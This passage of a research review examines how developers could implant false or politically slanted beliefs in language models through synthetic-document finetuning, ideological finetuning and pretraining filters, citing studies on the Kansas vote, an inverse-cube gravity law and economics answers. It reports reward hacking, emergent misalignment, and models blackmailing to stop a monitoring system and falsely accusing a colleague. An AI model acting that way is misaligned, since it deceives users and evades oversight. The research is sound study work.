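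The results for events after the cutoff deserve less weight. The unrevised model already gave many answers that fit the false version, because the real events were surprising and the false version was often that they hadn't happened. The unrevised model also declined to answer half of the direct questions about these events, and the SDF model declined a fifth. The rates exclude these refusals.

SDF beliefs also carried over to other languages. All the training documents were in English, but the models gave the same answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This is an advantage over weight edits, which often fail to carry over.

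Prompting scored well, so a model's use of a claim is not enough to establish that it believes the claim. Sutradhar and Roger ran similar tests on Qwen3-8B with claims from the same four classes. The original model, given a plain prompt, scored close to zero on every test under their stricter scoring rule, which excludes answers that cite the prompt. It often reasoned from the supplied claim, but it almost always said where the claim came from. Their prompt only stated the claim, while Slocum and colleagues wrote theirs to persuade, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

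### Does the model defend it?

If a model is only going along with a claim, challenging the claim should reveal this. Slocum and colleagues did so in several ways. In one test, they told the model in the system prompt that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a text containing the claim and asked what was false. In a third, Claude argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

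The researchers plot their results without listing the figures, so this table gives them in words:

| Test | Prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | High, except on egregious claims | Low | High, except on egregious claims |
| Consequences and estimates | High | Low | High |
| Told that it learned something false | Falls sharply | Low | Falls slightly |
| Asked to find the error in a text | Falls sharply | Low | Holds, except on the least plausible claims |
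| Four-turn debate | Often gives way | Low | Holds, except on some egregious claims |

The Kansas claim is the most useful example for a political revision. In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In the implanted story, the amendment passed 52% to 48%. When the system prompt warned the models that they had learned something false, the prompted model and the edited model both gave the real result, but the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information".

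The SDF model also failed to find the error when asked to criticise its own account. It raised a muddled point about whether a related abortion ban was still blocked, then confirmed that the amendment had passed. In the debate, Claude argued that such a narrow margin was unlikely to have had such immediate legal effects. The SDF model answered with details from its documents, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model eventually apologised and called its account problematic, though it never quite gave the real result.

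That debate mostly attacked the coherence of the story, which is a weaker challenge than presenting evidence against it. SDF models handled attacks on coherence well. When given an outside fact that contradicted their belief, they often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and accepted both the fact and the belief. Distracting material in the question did not change their belief either.

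The retrained models did much worse when the researchers simulated a web search that returned the true universe context, a full account of the truth. Their belief in the false account fell substantially. But the unrevised model was about as easy to move in the other direction, and often accepted the false context when its search returned it, so the drop doesn't prove that the old belief had survived retraining. Models evidently defer to detailed documents in their context, whatever they learned in training. This is a practical problem for developers, because a chatbot that searches the web will keep finding the account that its training replaced.

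Two further comparisons help rule out pretence. Slocum and colleagues told an unrevised model to pretend that a claim was true. It scored well on direct questions but poorly when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then put models in situations where a wrong answer would do real harm. The pretending model often dropped the claim, while SDF models kept subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff much more often. For those two kinds of claim, the SDF models probably weren't pretending, because they gave harmful wrong answers against their other training.

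### More time to think

A capable model might discover the falsehood by thinking longer. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six claims, including the cake and Kansas ones, in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They lengthened the reasoning by requiring up to 30 steps, asking for deeper analysis, telling the model to think for between five seconds and a working day, or forcing an exact number of tokens. In every case, they also told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable.

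None of this consistently reduced belief. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, the model reasoned about cakes for nearly 1,000 tokens, compared the commonly advised 350°F with 450°F, and chose 450°F. Across the experiment, models switched between the true and false claims during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When they did, they usually switched to the true claim if the false one was egregious, and to the false claim if it was plausible.

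The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model repeated itself beyond that. Current models reason usefully for far longer, so the result may not apply to them. The researchers also suggest that training for reasoning had given the model little practice in questioning its own factual beliefs. A model trained to check its premises might do better.

### A law the model applies and then rejects

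SDF's clearest failure concerns gravity. Newton's law says that the attraction between two masses falls with the square of the distance between them, and the implanted claim replaces the square with the cube:

F = Gm₁m₂/r³ in place of F = Gm₁m₂/r².

If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter under the real inverse square law and to an eighth under the false inverse cube law. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers showed it a text that stated the false law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as the error.

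When told that the text contained a falsehood and asked to name it, the gravity model chose the implanted claim itself. This suggests that it still had the inverse square law and could recover it when the question called for doubt. The request may seem unfair, since a model that has to name a falsehood will name something, but the Kansas model was under the same pressure and raised only a quibble. Asking the unrevised model to find the error in an accurate physics text would show how often such a request makes a model reject something it does believe.

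In this report's sense of the word, the gravity model does not believe the inverse cube law, because its answers depend on how someone asks. SDF seems to have given it a second account of gravity without removing the first. Belief in other egregious claims also fell substantially when the researchers asked for a critique, and in some cases fell further when they told the model that a different model had written the text. SDF also did not produce high belief in egregious claims on another hard test, in which a model reads the true and false contexts side by side and picks one.

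*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that whether a belief shifts with context probably depends mostly on its content, and much less on whether it came from finetuning. The gravity and Kansas results fit this well. The same method produced both beliefs, but an inverse cube law conflicts with much of the physics the model retains, while a vote in one state conflicts with very little.

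### Do the neighbouring beliefs move?

A small probe study, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, gives a less favourable picture of how beliefs spread. It used SDF on two smaller models, Llama-3 3B and 8B, with three false claims: the baking instructions, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and the idea that the results of arithmetic depend on location. For each claim, the author wrote 20 "downstream" statements that the claim should make more likely but not certain, along with their negations and 20 unrelated statements. A probe on the middle layer then converted the model's activations for each statement into a probability that the statement was true.

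The table shows how far the average probability moved after training.

| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking instructions | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking instructions | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Variable arithmetic | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
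| Variable arithmetic | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the 8B model, belief in the baking instructions rose by 0.38 and their consequences did not move. Jeffrey's rule gives a standard for judging this. If R is the implanted claim and B is a consequence, a coherent agent's credence in B should change by

ΔCr(B) = ΔCr(R) × [Cr(B | R) − Cr(B | not R)].

If a consequence is, for example, 0.3 more probable when the baking claim is true, its probability should have risen by 0.38 × 0.3, or about 0.11. The dwarf planet claim provides much less evidence about coherence. The 8B model gave it a probability of 0.85 before training, so belief in it had little room to rise. Some of its supposed consequences were also remote, such as schools having updated their science curricula in 2025.

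The probe's readings are also rough. The averages for a set of statements and their negations should add up to 1, but before training they added up to 0.87 for the baking consequences in the 8B model and 1.23 for arithmetic in the 3B model. With errors this large, the fall of 0.02 means only that the probe found no spread. Training on false claims also made true and false statements harder for the probe to separate.

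Model size might explain why Slocum and colleagues found so much more spread in a model with 70 billion weights. They repeated some tests on models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and the larger ones believed the claims at least as strongly. But those tests covered only the claims themselves, not their consequences. In the probe study, beliefs spread more in the 3B model than in the 8B one. The 3B model's unrelated beliefs also changed more, so some of its apparent coherence may have been indiscriminate change. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which probed models during further pretraining on repeated falsehoods, also found that susceptibility varied with size.

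The difference in method is a better explanation. Sutradhar and Roger's ordinary SDF models had only 8 billion weights, yet they used their implanted claims to answer questions about consequences and make rough estimates. In such tests, the model writes a long answer and can recall the claim and reason from it as it writes. The probe study read the model's activations on a finished statement, which leaves little room for reasoning. A model could therefore hold the new claim without changing its stored beliefs about ovens and bakeries, and still work out the right maintenance budget when asked.

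That would be good enough for many uses, but the coherence would be fragile. The model would be consistent when it recalled the new claim and would otherwise fall back on its old belief. Running both tests on the same large model would show whether this happens. So far, the two studies differ in their models, statements and measures.

### A belief that did not guide later learning

A model's beliefs should also affect what it learns next. Someone who thinks a rule is unjust draws a different lesson from breaking it than someone who respects it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether SDF beliefs affect later learning.

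Their subject was reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the task. For example, a model that has to write a program may make the program quit before any test can run. Earlier research found that models that learn to do this can start to misbehave more generally, including on matters unrelated to programming. Researchers can largely prevent this broader misbehaviour by stating in the system prompt during training that reward hacking is acceptable, although the model still learns to cheat.

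Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by teaching a model a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as good behaviour because it helps developers find and repair flaws. The corpus had roughly 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for one claim. The trained model passed a set of tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. It expressed the new view far more often than the original model, applied it in related tasks, maintained it in debate and approved of examples of its own cheating.

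The researchers next gave the original model and the SDF model the same reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, until both cheated almost every time. They measured misbehaviour by averaging ten scores, eight of them from an automated auditor's conversations with the model. The other two were how often the model tried to stop a planned monitoring system, for instance by blackmail, and how often it falsely accused a colleague.

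The SDF model behaved worse than the original model, though it should have behaved better if the new belief had guided what it learned. Its average score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs of the original model. The probability of the two sets of runs separating this completely by chance is about 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs. Because the SDF model had already scored badly on the monitoring test before reinforcement learning, the researchers repeated the comparison without that test. Reinforcement learning still raised the SDF model's score more, by 0.134 compared with 0.033 for the original model.

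SDF did guide later learning in a second experiment. This time the documents said that models that cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the SDF model justified actions by their consequences much more often, but the original model did not. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association but does not easily override one established in pretraining, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They suspect that their documents may even have strengthened that link.

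The result comes from one model and one training task, and Jose and Stastny warn that reward hacking may be unusually closely tied to ideas of misbehaviour. The belief was also partly a value judgement, whereas the cake and Kansas claims are matters of fact. Even so, the result exposes a gap in the behavioural tests. If a developer installs a new account of climate science, sees it pass every test and then trains the model for other work, the developer can't assume that the model will draw the lessons the new account implies.

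### Which political claims are plausible enough

Political claims fall into all four classes. A developer has the best chance of changing those about a single recent event, such as the outcome of a state referendum, the reason a coalition broke up or what happened to a tariff plan. These claims rest on a limited number of reports, and little else that the model knows would have to change. The Kansas case is the best evidence for this, because the model defended the false result even though the vote was well documented and its subject bitterly contested.

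Many disputes in economics probably resemble the subtle class. Specialists often disagree about how much a particular tariff raised prices or how many jobs a minimum wage increase eliminated, so the model may start with moderate credence in several answers. A developer should find it easier to move the model from one published estimate to another than to persuade it that children dream in black and white.

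Denying that the Earth has warmed since 1950 is closer to the Berlin Wall claim. That claim requires nearly everyone who saw, guarded or crossed the Wall before late 1989 to have been mistaken or lying, and denying warming requires much the same of the people who keep temperature records, measure glaciers and monitor the seas. SDF could probably get a model to state the denial and use it in many tasks, but evidence from the egregious class suggests the model would likely give it up when asked to criticise a text that asserts it.

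Claims that a major national election was stolen are harder to classify. They concern one event, like the Kansas claim, but pretraining data covers such an election in great detail, including its recounts, lawsuits and certifications. A developer can use the probability the model gives the false answer before training, which predicts fairly well how SDF will do. That probability can't predict how several such claims would interact. Slocum and colleagues tested their claims separately, and they say their work leaves open the question of large, interconnected systems of belief.

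## Moving from single facts to a political outlook

A political outlook contains far too many claims for a developer to write 40,000 documents about each. It would take much less work to train the model on a few hundred slanted answers about one subject and let the slant spread. Researchers use the term ideological generalisation when a political slant from a narrow training topic appears on topics absent from the training data. This helps a developer who wants to change the whole outlook, but it is a problem for one who wants to change only the model's views on economics.

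In an early study (*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*), Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six subjects. They removed questions that touched on more than one subject, then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 answers from one subject at a time. Training on right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 lean strongly to the right on science, and as few as 100 answers on one subject were enough to shift a model's leaning on others.

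Training data need not be entirely one-sided to shift a model's outlook. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on survey answers typical of different groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in varying proportions. The models' answers to survey questions left out of training also shifted, though less than their answers to the questions used in training. Most of that shift came as one group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and more lopsided mixtures added little.

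### Two hundred answers about economics

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tests whether harmless-looking data have the same effect. The researchers prepared 200 questions about economics, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. All the answers use dry academic prose, make defensible claims and pass content moderation. For example, the right-leaning answer on the best tax base recommends taxing consumption because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning answer recommends taxing capital gains and wealth because rich people hold most of both. The balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. The researchers checked that no answer strayed into other subjects, then trained a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

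To measure the result, they asked each model about other subjects and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The ideological shift for a prompt p on a dimension k, such as social values, is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, finetuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model),

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. A fall from 0.55 to 0.23, for instance, is a shift of −0.32. Graham and colleagues use "breadth" for the range of subjects on which the average shift is reliably different from zero. For these models it covered all ten of the main subjects:

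| Subject | Right-leaning data | Left-leaning data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
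| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

The slant even appeared in answers about holiday plans and food. As a negative control, the researchers asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and the answers barely changed. Because a language model used as a judge may be biased, they also asked 159 multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. The right-leaning model chose the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the left-leaning model 84%.

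A company could cause such a shift by accident. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant, moved it by an average of +0.15, nearly as much as the +0.17 from the left-leaning economics answers.

The trained models also became more extreme. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to test for hard-right views and 85 for hard-left ones, and scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. Separately, they asked each model eight open questions 20 times each, such as "What do you think about immigrants?"

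| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |

The right-leaning model unexpectedly scored slightly higher on the hard-left prompts than on the hard-right ones. Many of these prompts press for an extreme answer, so part of the increase probably comes from weaker resistance to pressure. The two directions differ sharply on the open questions, which apply no pressure. The right-leaning model's answer to a question about Asian people included the unprompted claim that group differences in behaviour are substantially heritable, which a developer who wanted a fiscally conservative assistant would not have asked for.

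The balanced data also moved the model, by about 0.05 to the right on average. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to the original model. Alternatively, the original model may lean left, in which case training it towards the middle would register as a move to the right.

Their replication on Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, gives some support to the second explanation. The balanced data moved Gemma furthest right, by −0.06, compared with −0.04 for the right-leaning data and +0.09 for the left-leaning data. But that shift took it from 0.58 to 0.52, close to the midpoint of the scale. On the multiple-choice test, the models fell in the expected order. The right-leaning Gemma chose the left-coded option 21% of the time, the balanced one 32%, the original 39% and the left-leaning one 46%. The effect is therefore not limited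 to GPT-4.1, though its size depends heavily on the model and the measure.

### What training adds to prompting

A developer could also show the model some slanted answers in its prompt. Graham and colleagues put five of the training answers in the system prompt of the original model and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. They call the difference between the two shifts amplification:

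amplification = Δ(finetuned model) − Δ(prompted model).

On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that training did (−0.21 compared with −0.26 for right-leaning examples, and +0.17 compared with +0.24 for left-leaning ones). On the ten other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt produced an average shift of about +0.15, three quarters of the shift from training. Right-leaning examples produced almost no average shift (about −0.01, compared with about −0.2 from training), and on criminal justice they moved the model slightly to the left.

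Graham and colleagues recommend this kind of prompting as a low-compute preview of what training will do. It would have worked reasonably well for the left-leaning data. For the right-leaning data, it would have led a developer to expect almost no spread, when training actually produced a lot of it.

### Inferring the writer

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. This fits Andreas's view that a language model simulates the people who write its text.

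An invented example shows why mild answers could have such a large effect. Suppose a model starts by treating two kinds of writer as equally likely. The first kind gives a right-leaning answer to an economics question 60% of the time, and the second kind 40%. Each right-leaning answer multiplies the odds on the first kind by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so after 20 such answers the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Suppose also that 80% of the first kind and 30% of the second favour longer prison sentences. The model's expectation that the writer favours them then rises from 55% to about 80%, although none of the answers mentioned prisons.

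The shift depends on tone as well as content, which fits this account. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning answers in the style of an ordinary chatbot but kept the content, the shift on criminal justice shrank from −0.32 to −0.11. The rewritten answers sound less like a particular economist and more like the assistant the model already was.

Further evidence comes from a related effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. When Betley's group presented the same flawed code as material for a security course,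 so that it no longer implied the writer meant harm, the effect largely disappeared.

Training data doesn't have to be malicious to change a model's behavior broadly. Terry (2026) recounts in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* that Betley's group also trained a model to give the 19th-century names for birds, and it started to behave in general as if it lived in that century. Old bird names are a clue to when the writer lived, and the model applied that period to its other answers too.

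Researchers have also looked for the inferred writer in the model's activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on separate sets of bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set made the model misbehave broadly, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, they found a feature they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the models trained on bad advice behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to web text and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The models seem to have learned these characters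 in pretraining, and the later training brought them out.

Nadaf points out that the spread could instead be a by-product of training, because some of the weight changes that teach the lesson may also affect unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that persona-based accounts depend too much on researchers' subjective ways of manipulating a model's internal representations.

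One of Graham and colleagues' results is also hard to explain by character alone. When asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road, the original model chose "right" over "left" 45% of the time. The model trained on right-leaning economics chose "right" 49% of the time, and the one trained on left-leaning economics 36%. Conservatives presumably don't turn right more often than other people, so some of the difference must come from associations between words.

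Terry's own experiment shows that a plausible guess about the writer can be wrong. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, the two changed in similar ways, both giving more support to gun rights and to abortion. They also became less coherent, and sometimes contradicted their own ratings when he asked for reasons. Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught them to express opinions, which the original model avoided doing.

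### Keeping the slant to one subject

Graham and colleagues' experiment with answers about economics shows that removing other subjects from the training data does not confine a slant. They also mixed in an equal number of ordinary helpful answers on programming and everyday tasks. This halved the left-leaning model's average shift to +0.10, but the model still leaned left on all ten subjects. The right-leaning model's average shift shrank to −0.02, with a reliable shift on only two subjects. They suggest that dilution weakens a slant more when the slant opposes the model's original leaning.

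Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry a slant from one subject to another. They worked with neurons, the individual numbers that a feed-forward network computes between its two matrices. For each of Chen and colleagues' six subjects, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model and ran both on the same text. They scored neuron i by the typical difference between its activations a in the two copies:

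Sᵢ = √(average over tokens of (aᵢ,right − aᵢ,left)²).

They kept the neurons with the highest scores, about 5% of the total. About 4.35% of the model's neurons qualified on all six subjects. They called these general political neurons and the others topic-specific. To check that these neurons affect the answers, they copied the activations of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model while it was writing. Its answers moved to the right on every subject. Copying the activations of the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on their own subject.

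Their remedy, InhibitFT, freezes the general neurons during training, so that the model has to learn the new stance with the rest of its weights. They measured the spread from training subject j with

R = √((1/5) Σ (Sᵢ − Sᵢ,original)²),

where the sum covers the other five subjects and S here is the model's political stance on a subject, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The table gives R for Llama-3.1-8B after training on right-leaning answers.

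| Training subject | Ordinary finetuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The average falls by a third, from 0.63 to 0.42, and the model still takes the intended stance on the training subject. In the study's three other models, which have 3 to 7 billion weights, the average falls by 35% to 40%. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of 20%, but for three of the four models this matches the absolute fall in R, not the fall relative to its starting value.

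Freezing random neurons doesn't help, so the method's choice of neurons matters. But about two thirds of the spread remains when the selected neurons are frozen, and training on science spreads almost as much as before. The method also requires twelve finetuned models to find the neurons, and freezing too many brings the spread back. When the selection is widened to 25%, R after training on crime rises from 0.43 to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on right-leaning training and small models.

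Work on emergent misalignment suggests that it may be difficult to confine the effects of training entirely to the intended lesson. Nadaf identified the directions in a 14-billion-parameter model's activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and removed them throughout the model's training on bad advice. Broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, but the model also failed to learn to give the bad advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one subject, and none reduced the broad misbehaviour while teaching the narrow lesson equally well.

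### A uniform outlook and a coherent one

This spread is useful to a developer who wants to change the whole outlook. A model that leans the same way on taxes, welfare and schools is less likely to contradict itself between conversations, and the developer doesn't have to write separate documents for each subject.

But this is uniformity of attitude, which is different from agreement between a fact and its consequences. If a model accepts that taxes on capital reduce investment, its growth forecasts should change. Its views on prisons should not, because the effect of a tax on investment is no evidence about prisons. Let R be the new claim about taxes and B a claim about prisons. Coherence depends on

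Cr(B | R is true),

while a model that is imitating a writer follows something closer to

Pr(the writer asserts B | the writer asserts R).

The second can be high even when R has no bearing on B, because people who hold one opinion often hold certain others. The model learned these associations from its pretraining text, and the developer has little control over them. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on a classical music lover's snobbish answers about taste. The model moved to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) and to the left on the environment (+0.08). Nobody planned that combination of views, though someone may hold it.

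A model trained to adopt political attitudes also picks up factual claims that its developer didn't plan. The model trained on right-leaning economics asserted that low-skilled immigration lowers native workers' wages, though its developer may have had no view on the question. No universe context explains how such claims fit the contrary evidence, so the model has to make up an explanation when a user raises that evidence.

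These scores also measure what models say. A model that has adopted a writer's voice might drop it under scrutiny, as the gravity model dropped its false law. A developer would have to run the tests of belief depth on subjects outside the training data to find out whether a political outlook acquired this way amounts to belief.

### Training on facts and training on stances

Implanted neutral facts seem to spread much less. In the larger model of the probe study, implanting the cake claim did not affect even the claims that follow from it, and Slocum and colleagues' precautions greatly reduced stray mentions of their new facts. A false oven temperature is weak evidence of its writer's politics. Synthetic documents also come from many imagined writers, whereas training on stances puts every answer in the assistant's own voice.

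None of these studies compared the two kinds of training on the same political questions. The closest evidence is an experiment on food safety by Graham and colleagues. They answered 100 questions accurately in plain scientific prose, then rewrote the same content in the tone of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. They scored the trained models' answers on other subjects from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous).

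| Subject | Original score | Shift after plain answers | Shift after wellness tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.06 | +0.49 |
| History | 0.11 | −0.08 | +0.35 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.18 | +0.55 |
| Hobbies and games | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 |

The wellness tone spread even though the content was accurate, so checking the facts isn't enough to contain a slant. The small shifts after plain answers are less reassuring than they look, because the original model was already close to zero on health and history and had little room to become more rigorous. On hobbies and games, where it had more room, the plain answers moved it as far as the wellness answers did, in the opposite direction.

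Training a model on a contested fact probably affects its wider outlook more than training it on an oven temperature, but less than training it on an openly political stance. "The Earth has not warmed since 1950" is a factual claim, but the people who write it tend to share other opinions, and a model may infer those opinions even from a dry technical report. A developer could weaken this association by putting the claim in documents from many kinds of writer, including some who don't share those opinions. The developer would still need to ask the model about crime, immigration and religion before and after training, since reading the documents wouldn't reveal a shift in those views.

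## Changing the training corpus, and whether the change survives later training

The methods described so far start with a model that has already learned the old account, and that account can resurface, as the real law of gravity did. A developer could instead change the corpus before pretraining, so that the model never learns the old account. Musk announced such a plan for Grok. This approach requires a new pretraining run. Most of the public evidence is about removing text, which researchers have studied as a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of models.

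### Removing whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to produce models with little knowledge of biological weapons by filtering the pretraining data in two stages. The first stage checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from relevant scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the corpus, are kept. The rest go to a small classifier, which estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted knowledge and removes those above a threshold. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

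The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining. They tested the models on questions about weapons-related biology in two formats. In one, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks one. In the other, the researchers present each answer separately and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. Guessing scores about 25%.

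| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Picks from four answers | Answers scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List only | List only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List only | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The second format is the better test of knowledge, because models can often spot the right answer to a multiple-choice question from how the options are worded. In that format, the filtered models showed almost no knowledge of the subject. Their general knowledge did not suffer. The most thorough filter added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

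Removing knowledge from the training data also lasts longer than suppressing it by finetuning. O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by finetuning the models on the scientific papers behind the test questions. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. Finetuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly weakened one such safeguard but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Researchers drew out Qwen3's suppressed knowledge of Xinjiang by writing the first word of an objection, but that method cannot recover facts a model never learned.

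### Removing single words

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document. An article on hydroponic farming may mention salmonella once, so a filter aimed at medicine must either discard the whole article or keep the medical content with it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology, the most closely related field.

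A small classifier labels each token in the corpus as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. In the milder version of the method, the model still reads the medical tokens but the loss leaves them out, so it does not learn to predict them. If mₜ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other,

loss = −Σ (1 − mₜ) log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The stronger version also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

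Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared how well filtered and unfiltered models predicted medical text. After the stronger version of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, with no visible loss on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

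Filtering depends on accurate labels, and even a small increase in the classifier's error rate made it much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. Labelling is easier for medicine, which has its own vocabulary, than for a political claim that people discuss in ordinary words.

### What a model can work out from the rest

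Removing the old account from the training corpus leaves the model with no account, rather than with a belief in the new one. A capable model could also work out the old account from the evidence that remains in the corpus.

Suppose a developer removes every passage that says the Earth has warmed since 1950, along with the temperature records. The corpus still contains reports of shrinking glaciers, rising seas, earlier grape harvests, lakes that freeze later and birds that migrate sooner. Suppose these five findings are independent, and each is four times as probable if the Earth has warmed as if it has not. A model that starts at even odds should reach odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of warming. That is about the same confidence as the temperature records gave in the earlier example. The numbers are invented, and a model may fail to put the findings together, as GPT-J often failed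 to combine facts it knew. But current models are less likely to fail in this way because they can reason at length in writing before they answer.

A filter will also miss some of the text it is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English pages. They warn that a sufficiently large model might learn a filtered subject from the few passages that remain, which would reverse the trend they found with model size.

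A filtered model can also read the missing account in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A chatbot that searches the web would recover a removed claim in the same way, and it would have no competing belief that would lead it to reject the claim.

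When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies that don't depend on particular facts. The vote count in a state referendum is knowledge of the first kind, but a general political slant is closer to a tendency, and a developer probably could not filter it out.

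### A partial removal: Kimi K3.1 Pro

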